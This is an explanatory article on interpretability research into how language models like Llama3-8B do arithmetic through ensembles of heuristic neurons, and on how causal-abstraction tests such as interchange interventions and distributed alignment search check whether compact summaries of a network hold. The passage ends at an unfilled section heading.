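# Compact causal summaries of heuristic ensembles in language models

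## What is a heuristic ensemble, and why would anyone want to summarise it?

A heuristic ensemble is a large collection of simple pattern detectors inside a neural network whose small contributions add up to the network's answer. Most of the evidence for such ensembles comes from large language models solving short arithmetic problems such as "226 - 68 =". A model that answers 158 may have one detector that responds when the result lies between 150 and 180, another that responds when the first number is even, and thousands more like them, rather than a procedure for subtracting column by column. No single detector is enough to produce the answer. Researchers often call this a "bag of heuristics". Summarising it would mean replacing the thousands of detectors with a causal description that has only a few variables, such as "estimate the size of the result, then fix its last digit", and that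 still predicts what the network does.

### How a language model produces a number

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a number. The Llama 3 models, a family from Meta whose internals anyone can inspect, treat every whole number from 0 to 999 as one token. So "226 - 68 =" has four tokens and its answer has one, which means the model has to produce 158 in a single step, without writing out any intermediate work.

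At each token position, the model holds a vector of several thousand numbers and passes it through a series of layers (32 in Llama3-8B, the main model discussed below). Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes the vector at its own position. Both blocks add their output to the vector rather than overwrite it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced this view in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token. Because the blocks' outputs are added together, researchers can examine what one part contributes to the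 final decision without interpreting the whole model at once, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*.

The parts that matter here are the neurons of the MLP blocks, about 14,000 per layer in Llama3-8B. Each neuron has a key vector and a value vector, both fixed in training. The key determines when the neuron fires: the better the residual stream matches the key, the higher the neuron's activation. The value determines what the neuron writes, because the block adds the value vector to the residual stream in proportion to the activation. With $h_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ for its value vector, the output of the whole block is

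$$\sum_i h_i \mathbf{v}_i .$$

(Llama 3 computes $h_i$ from two key vectors instead of one, but the sum is the same.) A value vector has the same length as the residual stream, so researchers can convert it directly into logits to see which answers the neuron raises.

Researchers intervene on a model's activations to learn what its answer depends on, because observing them shows only what correlates with the answer. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt and store its activations, then run it on a second prompt with one stored activation replacing the model's own. If the output moves toward the answer to the first prompt, the patched component carries something the answer depends on. A circuit is a subset of components that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a task.

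### The arithmetic circuit

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic neither by running a general procedure nor by retrieving memorised examples. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which are all old and weak next to the best models of 2026 and differ a lot in skill. With operands up to 300, Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right, while Pythia-6.9B gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. The detailed results below are for Llama3-8B, and the other three models gave similar ones.

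To find the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 problems for each of the four basic operations, keeping only problems that the model answers correctly. They then patched. While the model processed "226 - 68 =", they replaced the output of one attention head (a subunit of an attention block) or one MLP block, at one position, with the value it takes on an unrelated problem such as "21 + 17 =". Writing $r$ for the right answer (158), $r'$ for the answer to the other problem (38), and $P$ and $P^*$ for the model's probabilities before and after the patch, they scored the component by

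$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1 .$$

A patch that changes nothing scores 0. The score is high when the patch makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely, relative to their probabilities before the patch.

Very few attention heads scored high. Three of them matter for all four operations. One copies the first number to the final position (the "=" sign), another copies the operator and the third copies the second number. Before this copying, the MLP block in the first layer adds numerical detail to each number. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, and another responds to numbers that end in 8. The MLP blocks in the second half of the network process the combined information at the final position. Nikankin and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the answer out of the network at every layer and position. The classifiers succeeded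 only at the final position and only from layer 16 onward, which indicates that the late MLP blocks produce the answer.

How much of the model's arithmetic does this circuit account for? The reported figure is a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four operations, and it is easy to misread. To get it, the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation over many arithmetic prompts. They then took the logit of the correct answer and divided it by the highest logit of any token. Call this ratio $NL$. Faithfulness rescales it so that the full model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged out scores 0:

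$$F = \frac{NL(\text{circuit}) - NL(\text{nothing})}{NL(\text{full model}) - NL(\text{nothing})} .$$

So 0.96 is a normalised logit, not an accuracy. If the correct token has a logit of 24 and some wrong token has 25, the ratio $NL$ is 0.96 and the model still gives the wrong answer. Nikankin and colleagues fairly call the ratio a proxy for accuracy, but the measurement doesn't support their looser claim that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. Faithfulness scores also depend on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the network, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. A related measure they examined, the share of the gap between a right and a wrong logit that the circuit recovers, can even fall below 0% or exceed 100%. A score of 0.96 is good evidence that the circuit contains most of what matters,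 but it doesn't support a more precise claim.

### Heuristic neurons and their types

An MLP block with 14,000 neurons is still too coarse to explain much, so Nikankin and colleagues repeated the patching one neuron at a time. Only a small number of neurons had a large effect, and roughly 45% of the important neurons for any one operation were unique to it. The researchers therefore treated addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as four circuits. For each, they kept the 200 highest-scoring neurons in each late layer, about 1.5% of the layer, and set the rest to their averages. Faithfulness stayed high with these 3,200 neurons per operation, spread over 16 layers.

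The same is true of other tasks besides arithmetic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is") and reached near-perfect faithfulness with about 200 MLP neurons in total.

To find out what the 3,200 neurons respond to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation on a grid, with the first operand on one axis and the second on the other. Many of the plots showed patterns that a person can name at a glance. For example, neuron 12,439 in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as "226 - 68 =". The researchers defined five types of heuristic by hand.

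| Type | The neuron fires when | An example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in some interval | Layer 31, addition: sums from 240 to 270. The answers it raises most are 254, 255 and 253 |
| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a given remainder on division by a small number | Layer 29, subtraction: results divisible by 8. It raises 192, 384 and 288 |
| Digit pattern | an operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Layer 31, addition: results with a 6 in the tens place. It raises 164, 163 and 464 |
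| Identical operands | both operands are the same number | Layer 30, subtraction: it raises 0 |
| Multi-result (division only) | the result is one of two to four unrelated values | Layer 24: results 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

Some of these neurons directly raise the logits of fitting answers, and Nikankin and colleagues call them direct heuristics. Others respond to a condition on a single operand, such as "the first number is below 50", and don't raise the logits of sensible answers. These indirect heuristics seem to supply features to neurons in later layers.

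Crude rules like these can add up to an exact answer. Suppose three neurons fire on "226 - 68 =". One raises the scores of all answers from 150 to 180, another those from 130 to 160, and the third those ending in 8. The answers 168 and 155 each get a boost from two neurons, but only 158 gets one from all three. No neuron in this example singles out 158, and nothing computes a difference at the last step. The real ensemble works on the same principle, with many more neurons of unequal strength.

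An automatic procedure assigned the types. For a heuristic that covers $k$ prompts, it took the $k$ prompts on which the neuron is most active (weighted, for direct heuristics, by how much the neuron raises the right answer) and counted how many of them the heuristic covers. If the heuristic covered at least 60%, the neuron received that label, and one neuron could receive several. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operation, 91% got at least one label. This figure is impressive but somewhat generous, because a neuron can miss 40% of the prompts its label covers and still keep the label. The procedure also had many intervals, remainders and digit patterns to try on each neuron, and with no ground truth to check against, the researchers set the threshold by estimating errors manually. They acknowledge that the types are limited to ones humans recognised. The 91% figure therefore means that most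 of the important neurons have a recognisable tendency, which is a weaker claim than that the labels describe what those neurons do.

### Removing heuristics

Two knockout experiments tested whether the labels have anything to do with how the model gets its answers.

In one experiment, Nikankin and colleagues removed one whole type of heuristic at a time. For example, they set every neuron labelled "the first operand is even" to zero, then tested the model on 100 problems with an even first operand and 100 without. Accuracy fell further on the problems the heuristic covers, as it should if the labels are right. On those problems it fell by an average of 29 points, from 95% to about 66%. They give two reasons why it didn't fall further. Some neurons have poor recall, meaning that they don't activate on many problems their label covers, so they were contributing little there. The model also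 uses several unrelated types of heuristic on every problem, so when one type is removed, the others still promote the right answer.

In the other experiment, the researchers worked out which heuristics should apply to each problem, given its operands and correct result, and removed the neurons that scored highest for those heuristics. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons, chosen at random from those whose heuristics did not apply. Removing the neurons for the applicable heuristics reduced accuracy far more, both in the small models and in Llama3-70B. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

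This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the labels alone were enough to identify which neurons a given problem depends on, without examining how the model processed that problem. However, a neuron labelled "result between 150 and 180" may also write other things into the residual stream, and setting it to zero removes those too. The knockouts therefore show that the labels identify the right neurons, but not that a label captures everything relevant about its neuron.

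Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, so its errors were not associated with a shortage of heuristics. Together, however, all the heuristic neurons raised the correct answer slightly more on the problems the model got right. This difference is small and probably a poor guide to whether the model will fail on a particular problem.

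The ensemble also does not seem to be left over from an earlier, tidier method. Nikankin and colleagues examined published training snapshots of Pythia from step 23,000, the earliest with decent arithmetic, to the last at step 143,000. The finished model's heuristic neurons accumulated gradually, and those already present at each snapshot accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution on average. Knocking out applicable neurons did as much damage early in training as late. Pythia is poor at arithmetic even when finished, so these results are little guide to whether a more capable model might switch to a better method.

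### The same neurons in words and code

All of these problems were written in bare symbols. If a model used different neurons for "226 - 68 =" and for a story about someone who has 226 apples and gives away 68, each phrasing would have its own ensemble, and a single description would be unlikely to cover them all.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, July 2026) compared how three Llama 3 models, with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters, handle the same arithmetic problems written as symbols, word problems and Python code. It ranked the neurons by importance separately for each format and measured how far the three rankings agree. Agreement peaked at 50 to 100 neurons per layer and then declined. It ought to have kept rising further down the rankings if the formats merely drew on one big pool of general-purpose neurons. The most important neurons are largely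 common to the three formats, and the less important ones are more specific to one.

The model's arithmetic also depends heavily on the shared neurons. When Naganna and colleagues averaged out all the other late-layer neurons, faithfulness for addition and subtraction came close to that of the full model once the circuit included roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division recovered more slowly. Averaging out only the shared neurons caused severe damage, while averaging out the same number of random neurons caused almost none. Both tests left the attention blocks and the first half of the network intact, so the finding applies to the late MLP blocks, not the whole computation from prompt to answer.

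In their most striking experiment, Naganna and colleagues collected problems that the model solves in one format but fails in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this fixed more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. In division it fixed about 90% when the successful run was a word problem, and a less stable share when it was code. Copying random neurons fixed almost nothing. They infer that a failure in one format comes from a shared circuit in the wrong state rather than a separate, worse circuit. That seems right but incomplete. The copied activations come from a run that had already reached the right answer to the same problem, and these neurons write the answer, so the repair shows that the late neurons can deliver the answer in either format.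 The experiment leaves open why they were in the wrong state, which is a question about earlier parts of the network.

They also applied the five-type scheme to the shared neurons in each format and measured how often a neuron was assigned the same family of heuristics (such as "range of the result") in all three. On average only 30.6% were in Llama-3-8B, with addition highest at 53.9% and multiplication lowest at 20.1%. Partial agreement was much better, with an average overlap of 0.75 between any two formats on a scale from 0 to 1. Both figures are far above chance, since shuffling the labels at random gave about 5% exact matches for addition. The labels therefore reflect something real about the neurons, but they also depend partly on the prompts used to assign them, which makes it hard to treat a neuron's type as a fixed fact about it.

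### Why a labelled list is not enough

Even if every label is correct, the account of subtraction in Llama3-8B is a list of 3,200 neurons, each with one or two types, and there are three more lists for the other operations. To predict the model's answer to "226 - 68 =" from the list, one has to look up every neuron's activation and value vector and add up 3,200 contributions, which amounts to running the second half of the network by hand. The types alone would not be enough to predict the answer, since counting the applicable ones did not even separate right answers from wrong ones.

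There is also no obvious way to shorten the list by keeping only the neurons that always matter. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate neuron circuit for each of 1,000 examples in each of six tasks, including addition. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. These neurons do matter to their task in particular, since ablating them lowered accuracy on it by 27 to 29 points more than ablating another task's recurring neurons did. Li and Subramani conclude that neuron-level circuits are too fine-grained to characterise a task in general. Some of the variation may be noise, because each circuit contained the top tenth of all neurons in the model, at least 23,000 of them. But we would expect low recurrence from a heuristic ensemble, because a neuron for results between 150 and 180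 has no reason to matter when the answer is 38.

A summary would first have to identify a few quantities that the neurons jointly represent, which the list does not do. There are hints that such quantities exist. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 addition neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. These neurons fall into separate groups, and each group tracks the sum on a cycle of a different length.

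It would also need a rule for combining those quantities, and the rule should predict the model's mistakes as well as its successes. For example, in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler task, asking models which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. They compared how well several short explanations predicted the model's preference, rather than sorting neurons into types. In the model Qwen3-4B-Base, on metric lengths, a weighted sum of two cues (which number is larger, and which unit is larger) explained 82% of the variation, while the true difference between the quantities explained 69%. Among near-ties, where the model makes most of its mistakes, the two cues explained 76% and the true difference only 2%. A person can remember two cues and their weights, and use them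 to guess where the model will go wrong.

A summary can predict a network's outputs and still be wrong about how the network gets them, since many different procedures give 158 for "226 - 68 =". It therefore also has to specify where in the network each of its variables is located, and its predictions have to hold when an experimenter changes the network's state there. The usual test is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the experimenter uses the summary to predict the patched network's answer beforehand. If a model adds by combining a rough size with a last digit, then taking the size from "62 + 91 =" and the last digit from "24 + 13 =" should make it answer 157.

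## How can one test whether a summary is true of a network?

The usual method treats the summary and the network as two causal models and checks whether they still agree after an experimenter interferes with both. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. In a network, the variables are the activations and the rules come from the weights. A summary has only a few variables, with rules a person can write down. An intervention sets some variables to chosen values, overriding their rules, and leaves the other rules unchanged.

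A schoolbook summary of two-digit addition makes a convenient example, whether or not any language model adds this way. Write $t_1, t_2$ for the tens digits of the two numbers and $u_1, u_2$ for their units digits. The summary has one intermediate variable, the carry $C$:

$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u_1 + u_2 \ge 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{answer} = 10\,(t_1 + t_2 + C) + \big((u_1 + u_2) \bmod 10\big)$$

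For 34 + 45, the carry is 0 and the answer is 79. If an experimenter changes the carry to 1, a network that really adds by using a carry should answer 89, even though that is the wrong sum.

### Translating between the network and the summary

To compare the summary with the network, one has to specify an alignment between the summary's variables and parts of the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines an alignment as a separate set of activations for each variable, together with a function that translates the values of those activations into values of the variable. Most activations can go unassigned. The translation is obvious for inputs and outputs, since the answer is the token with the highest logit. For an intermediate variable such as the carry, one has to run experiments to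 find out whether a good translation exists.

Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the network, $\mathcal{H}$ for the summary and $\tau$ for the translation. The summary is a constructive causal abstraction of the network if, for every input $\mathbf{x}$ and every intervention that sets activations $\mathbf{I}$ to values $\mathbf{i}$,

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathbf{I} \leftarrow \mathbf{i}}(\mathbf{x})\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(\mathbf{I} \leftarrow \mathbf{i})}\big(\tau(\mathbf{x})\big).$$

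For a summary to be true of a network, two procedures must give the same result. In the first, the experimenter intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result into the summary's terms. In the second, the experimenter translates the input and the intervention into those terms first, and then intervenes on the summary.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) interprets a network state by looking at the input that produced it. If the network reaches a state while processing 27 + 18, that state means "carry = 1", because the summary gives 27 + 18 a carry of 1. States that no input produces have no translation, so writing arbitrary numbers into the network doesn't test the summary, because the summary has no corresponding intervention to compare with. The standard tool is therefore the interchange intervention, which alters the network's run on one input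 (the base) by copying in a state from its run on another (the source). If two inputs lead to the same state but the summary gives them different carries, the summary is false under that alignment.

*Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a short survey, traces the theory of causal abstraction to general work on causal models from 2017 and 2018. Researchers have also used it to analyse weather patterns and human brains. Neural networks are much easier to analyse this way because an experimenter can read and overwrite every variable exactly.

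### Swapping a carry

Suppose the base is 34 + 45 and the source is 27 + 18. The experimenter takes the part of the network's state that the alignment assigns to the carry and copies its value from the source run into the base run. The source has a carry and the base doesn't, so the summary predicts that the network's answer will change from 79 to 89.

It isn't enough for the answer to change. Different contents in the copied part would lead to different answers:

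| What the copied part holds | Patched answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the answer depends on | 79 |
| The carry alone | 89 |
| The full sum of the units digits (15 instead of 9) | 85 |
| The whole answer | 45 |

Only 89 supports the carry summary, and one success could be luck. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of successes over many pairs. For a set $D$ of pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$,

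$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathcal{L}_{b \leftarrow s} = \mathcal{H}_{b \leftarrow s}\,\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{b \leftarrow s}$ is the network's answer to the base after the swap, $\mathcal{H}_{b \leftarrow s}$ is the summary's answer after the same swap, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If every base is paired with itself, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to how often the network and the summary give the same ordinary answer.

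### From exact to approximate

The definition of constructive abstraction allows no exceptions, and trained networks almost never meet it. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) relaxed it by measuring the distance between the results of the two routes and taking the largest distance over all interventions. In the theory paper, Geiger and colleagues leave open how to measure the distance, how likely each intervention is, and how to combine the distances into one number. Scoring each result as a match or a mismatch and averaging the scores gives IIA.

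One of their examples shows that the choice between maximum and average error matters. Suppose a system adds whole numbers correctly, and the proposed summary rounds both numbers down to a multiple of ten before adding. If the true sum is also rounded down, the summary matches it when the units digits don't carry and is 10 too low when they do. The summary's largest error is 10 and its average error is 4.5.

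*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) still uses the maximum, defining the error of an abstraction as the largest gap between translating first and translating last. For a heuristic ensemble, a worst-case measure of matches would be nearly useless, because some swap among thousands of overlapping neurons will surely go wrong. An average is more forgiving, but it doesn't show how the failures are distributed. An IIA of 90% could mean that the summary fails occasionally on all kinds of problem, or that it fails completely on one kind that makes up a tenth of the sample. When IIA is middling, it can be worth splitting the inputs, as a later section discusses.

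### Why half marks can mean nothing

An average also depends on which pairs go into it, and for the carry this makes raw IIA misleading. If the units digits are random, a first digit of $u$ produces a carry with exactly $u$ of the ten possible second digits (a 7 needs at least a 3, so 3 to 9 will do). The number of carrying combinations is therefore 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 out of 100. A randomly chosen base and source both have a carry with probability 0.45² and both lack one with probability 0.55², so they agree on the carry with probability

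$$0.45^2 + 0.55^2 = 0.505 .$$

Whenever they agree, the summary predicts that the swap will not change the answer. A patch that does nothing matches the prediction in all these cases, so it scores 50.5% on a network that adds correctly.

The obvious remedy is to report results separately for pairs whose carries differ, where the empty patch scores 0. Suppose a patch has an IIA of 75% and never disturbs the answer when the carries agree. It then succeeds on only (0.75 − 0.505) / 0.495, or about 49%, of the pairs where the answer should change. The pairs with matching carries are still useful for detecting a patch that transfers more than the carry. A patch that copied the whole answer from the source, for example, would fail on nearly all of them. Published benchmark scores for the carry variable, discussed later, should be compared with the empty patch's score.

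### Finding the right part of the network

So far the alignment has simply been given. The simplest way to find one is to try sets of neurons, but this can fail even when the network plainly contains the variable. In the paper on alignments, Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that takes two bits $x_1$ and $x_2$ and decides whether both are 1. It has two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

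and it answers yes if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. It gets all four inputs right. The natural summary has one variable for each bit and answers yes if both are 1.

Suppose we match the first bit with $h_1$, and let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). According to the summary, changing the base's first bit to 1 should turn its answer from no to yes. But when we replace the base's $h_1$ with the source's value of 0.60 and keep the base's $h_2$ of 0.94, the two add up to 1.54, and the network still answers no. The summary fails under this alignment only because the hidden neurons hold the two bits rotated by 20 degrees, so that each neuron contains some of both.

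Undoing the rotation before swapping fixes this. Rotating the hidden vectors back by 20 degrees gives (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's turns the base's vector into (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives hidden activations of 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network answers yes.

Here the right angle was known in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns it for a network of any size:

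1. The experimenter picks a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions $k$ for the variable, and starts from an arbitrary rotation $R$ of the activations there.
2. For many pairs of base and source, the summary supplies the answer that should follow from swapping the variable.
3. For each pair, the procedure rotates both activation vectors with $R$, copies the first $k$ coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish.
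4. It compares the network's output probabilities with the answer from step 2 and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network's weights and the summary stay frozen throughout.

If $A$ is the matrix made of the first $k$ rows of $R$, the swap in step 3 amounts to

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{h}_b + A^{\top} A\,(\mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{h}_b),$$

so it replaces the part of the base's activation that lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace and leaves the rest alone.

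Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network trained to answer yes if the objects match within both of two pairs or within neither. The summary checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100%, while the best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. In the third layer, the IIA of DAS was close to 50%, no better than guessing. These scores are for the pairs DAS was trained on, so they're somewhat inflated.

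A second experiment showed that even a perfect IIA for a variable doesn't establish that the network has already computed it. The network was BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. DAS found a subspace with 100% IIA for the variable "the first word entails the second" (as "dog" entails "mammal"). But a further rotation could split this subspace into parts that held the identities of the two words, with an IIA of about 97%. Later layers could still work out the relation from these identities. The same attempt failed on the equality network (about 51% IIA), so the first layer of that network had already computed the equality.

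The same confusion can arise with the carry. A subspace that holds the digits 7 and 8 could turn 79 into 89 as well as one that holds "carry = 1", if the last digit of the answer comes from somewhere else. IIA alone can't distinguish the two subspaces, so researchers need a separate test for the digits.

### Can a flexible enough alignment fit anything?

DAS allows only rotations, but the theory permits an alignment to transform the activations in any reversible way before the swap, including nonlinear ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative without such a restriction, because any summary that solves the task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for interventions that copy states from real inputs.

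The proof needs five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct. Every layer must also have some state that would produce each possible answer. The network must be large enough to fit the summary's variables in the right order, and it must solve the task. The second and third assumptions show roughly why the result holds. If a layer's state still determines the input, a flexible map can itself calculate any variable of the summary from that state and put the result in the coordinates reserved for that variable. If every answer is reachable, the map can send each swapped combination to a state that happens to produce the answer the summary predicts.

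The existence of such a map doesn't guarantee that training would find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They replaced the rotation with a trained reversible neural network and tested it on indirect object identification, a task in which a prompt such as "Ann and Tom went out. Tom gave a book to" should continue with "Ann". Their summary has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With the reversible network as the map, IIA was perfect for models of every size even before the models were trained, when their weights were random. When the map was restricted to rotations, IIA rose over the course of the model's training roughly in step with its skill at the task, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

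One response is to use only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly, but admit they can't justify it in general. Even with linear maps, they sometimes found that IIA was higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned some of the task. Researchers have mostly accepted the restriction anyway. For example, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, November 2026) uses only linear maps and cites Sutter and colleagues' result as the reason.

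Testing on held-out inputs is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low, though it had stayed high on new sentences with familiar names. So it matters what is new about the held-out inputs. For the carry, a random split of addition problems would be a weak test, because there are only 100 combinations of units digits and a map that has memorised which ones carry will do well on any new problem. A better test would keep some combinations out of training.

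A third safeguard is to run the same search on a network with random weights, which has no algorithm to find. Geiger and colleagues did this for DAS on the equality task. On small random networks, DAS could not beat chance, but IIA rose when they made the hidden layer far larger than the 16-dimensional input. They read the result as a sign that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure, which seems too generous given the rise in the large networks. Language models also have wide layers, and a rotation has many adjustable numbers (choosing a single direction in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions takes 767). Because a rotation is linear, a spurious fit is harder to find but still possible, so an IIA score is much more informative when compared with the score for a random copy of the same model.

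### Can a patch create the variable it seems to find?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a problem that occurs even with linear maps. Patching along a direction changes the answer if the activation along that direction differs between base and source and the direction also affects the output. The patched direction can combine two unrelated directions, each with only one of these properties.

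Their toy example is a network that outputs its input. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden units $(x, 0, x)$ and computes its output as $2h_2 + h_3$. The third unit carries the signal. The first is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it weren't always 0. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units, with base 1 and source 5, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source's, although the third unit hasn't changed. This happens because the patch uses the difference between base and source in the disconnected unit to make the dormant unit nonzero.

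Language models have plenty of room for this in their MLP blocks. In GPT-2 Small, each block has 3,072 neurons that write into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything downstream. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find single directions for the order of the names in the indirect object task. They searched the neurons of a middle MLP block that earlier work had found to play no significant part, and the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much of the logit gap between the two names each patch closed, with the share of answers that changed in brackets. A value above 100% means that the preference flipped on average.

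| What the patch replaces | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything there | −8% (0.0%) | 124% (54.8%) |
| The direction that DAS found | 47% (4.2%) | 141% (74.8%) |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 14% (0.2%) | 128% (63.1%) |

One direction in the MLP block had a far larger effect than the whole block, but removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. A direction in the residual stream kept its effect after the same removal. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual-stream direction is real.

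Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answer that the check in the last row would also reject good directions. They apply it to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right one. Removing its disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But they use this vector at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length one. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the result worse, but rescaled to length one, the vector gives exactly 5, so the good direction passes. The toy network can't settle the dispute, because it has a single output, and in that case the rescaled check passes every direction that affects the output, including the illusory one.

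Their more general point holds up better. Real inputs also cause variation in the disconnected dimensions, so a good direction need not exclude them. Which unit "carries the signal" also depends on the coordinates used to describe the hidden layer. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the toy network a change of coordinates swaps the good and illusory directions. They reply that in a real model such a change would have to mix the MLP neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components.

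The two groups agree on the measurements, since Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. They disagree about what the 4% means. Wu and colleagues see it as a failure to find anything. They consider the 47% an artefact of the measure, because a drop in the model's probability for the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would close half of the gap without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit measure because several components often share a signal, and three components that each closed half the gap would together change the answer.

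Wu and colleagues are more clearly right about a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts. A direction that only has to turn "Rome" into "Paris" fits the trivial summary "return the source's answer". DAS needs many training pairs and separate test pairs.

The reply is partly reassuring, since nobody would accept a summary with an IIA of 4%. But the illusory direction in the toy network is linear and works for every possible input, so restricting the test to linear maps or using held-out inputs would not expose it. Comparing the patch with one that replaces the whole component, as in the first row of the table, does help. Such illusions matter especially for heuristic ensembles because heuristic neurons sit inside MLP blocks, where the problem is worst. Llama3-8B, too, has several times as many neurons per layer as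 dimensions in its residual stream. It is safer to look for a summary's variables in the residual stream, after the neurons have written to it.

### What if several summaries pass?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that these tests did not single out one explanation of a network. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal test on the same network, and one algorithm could pass it in different subspaces.

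Two summaries can both fit a network without conflicting. In the equality experiment, a summary with both equalities and a summary with only the left one each reached an IIA of 99% on the same network, but the second is a less detailed version of the first. The problem is more serious when two summaries describe different procedures and the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. None of the three safeguards above is designed for this. A linear alignment that works on new inputs and fails on a random network may still be one of several that do. Méloux and colleagues point to an approach that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria, which should reduce the number of acceptable explanations but doesn't guarantee that only one is left.

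IIA is limited partly because it depends only on the answer that the summary gives after a swap, not on the summary's internal steps, as Muratore and Mathis observe. Their method therefore needs no full summary. To test the carry, the experimenter lists the two possible sums, with and without a carry, and states which should follow from a swap. But a high IIA for the carry supports only what the summary implies about changing the carry. Testing the rest of the summary, such as how the network gets the last digit, requires other swaps.

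Rival summaries are easiest to tell apart using swaps for which they predict different answers. Suppose the base is again 34 + 45 and the source is 27 + 18. Under the carry summary, swapping the carry gives 89. Under a summary that combines a rough size with a last digit, swapping the rough size should give the number near 45 that ends in 9, which is 49. Both predictions could be right in different subspaces of one network, in which case the network would contain both variables. If only one is right, that is a reason to prefer its summary, and testing the network on ordinary sums could not have provided that reason.

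## How can a rough magnitude and a last digit give an exact sum?

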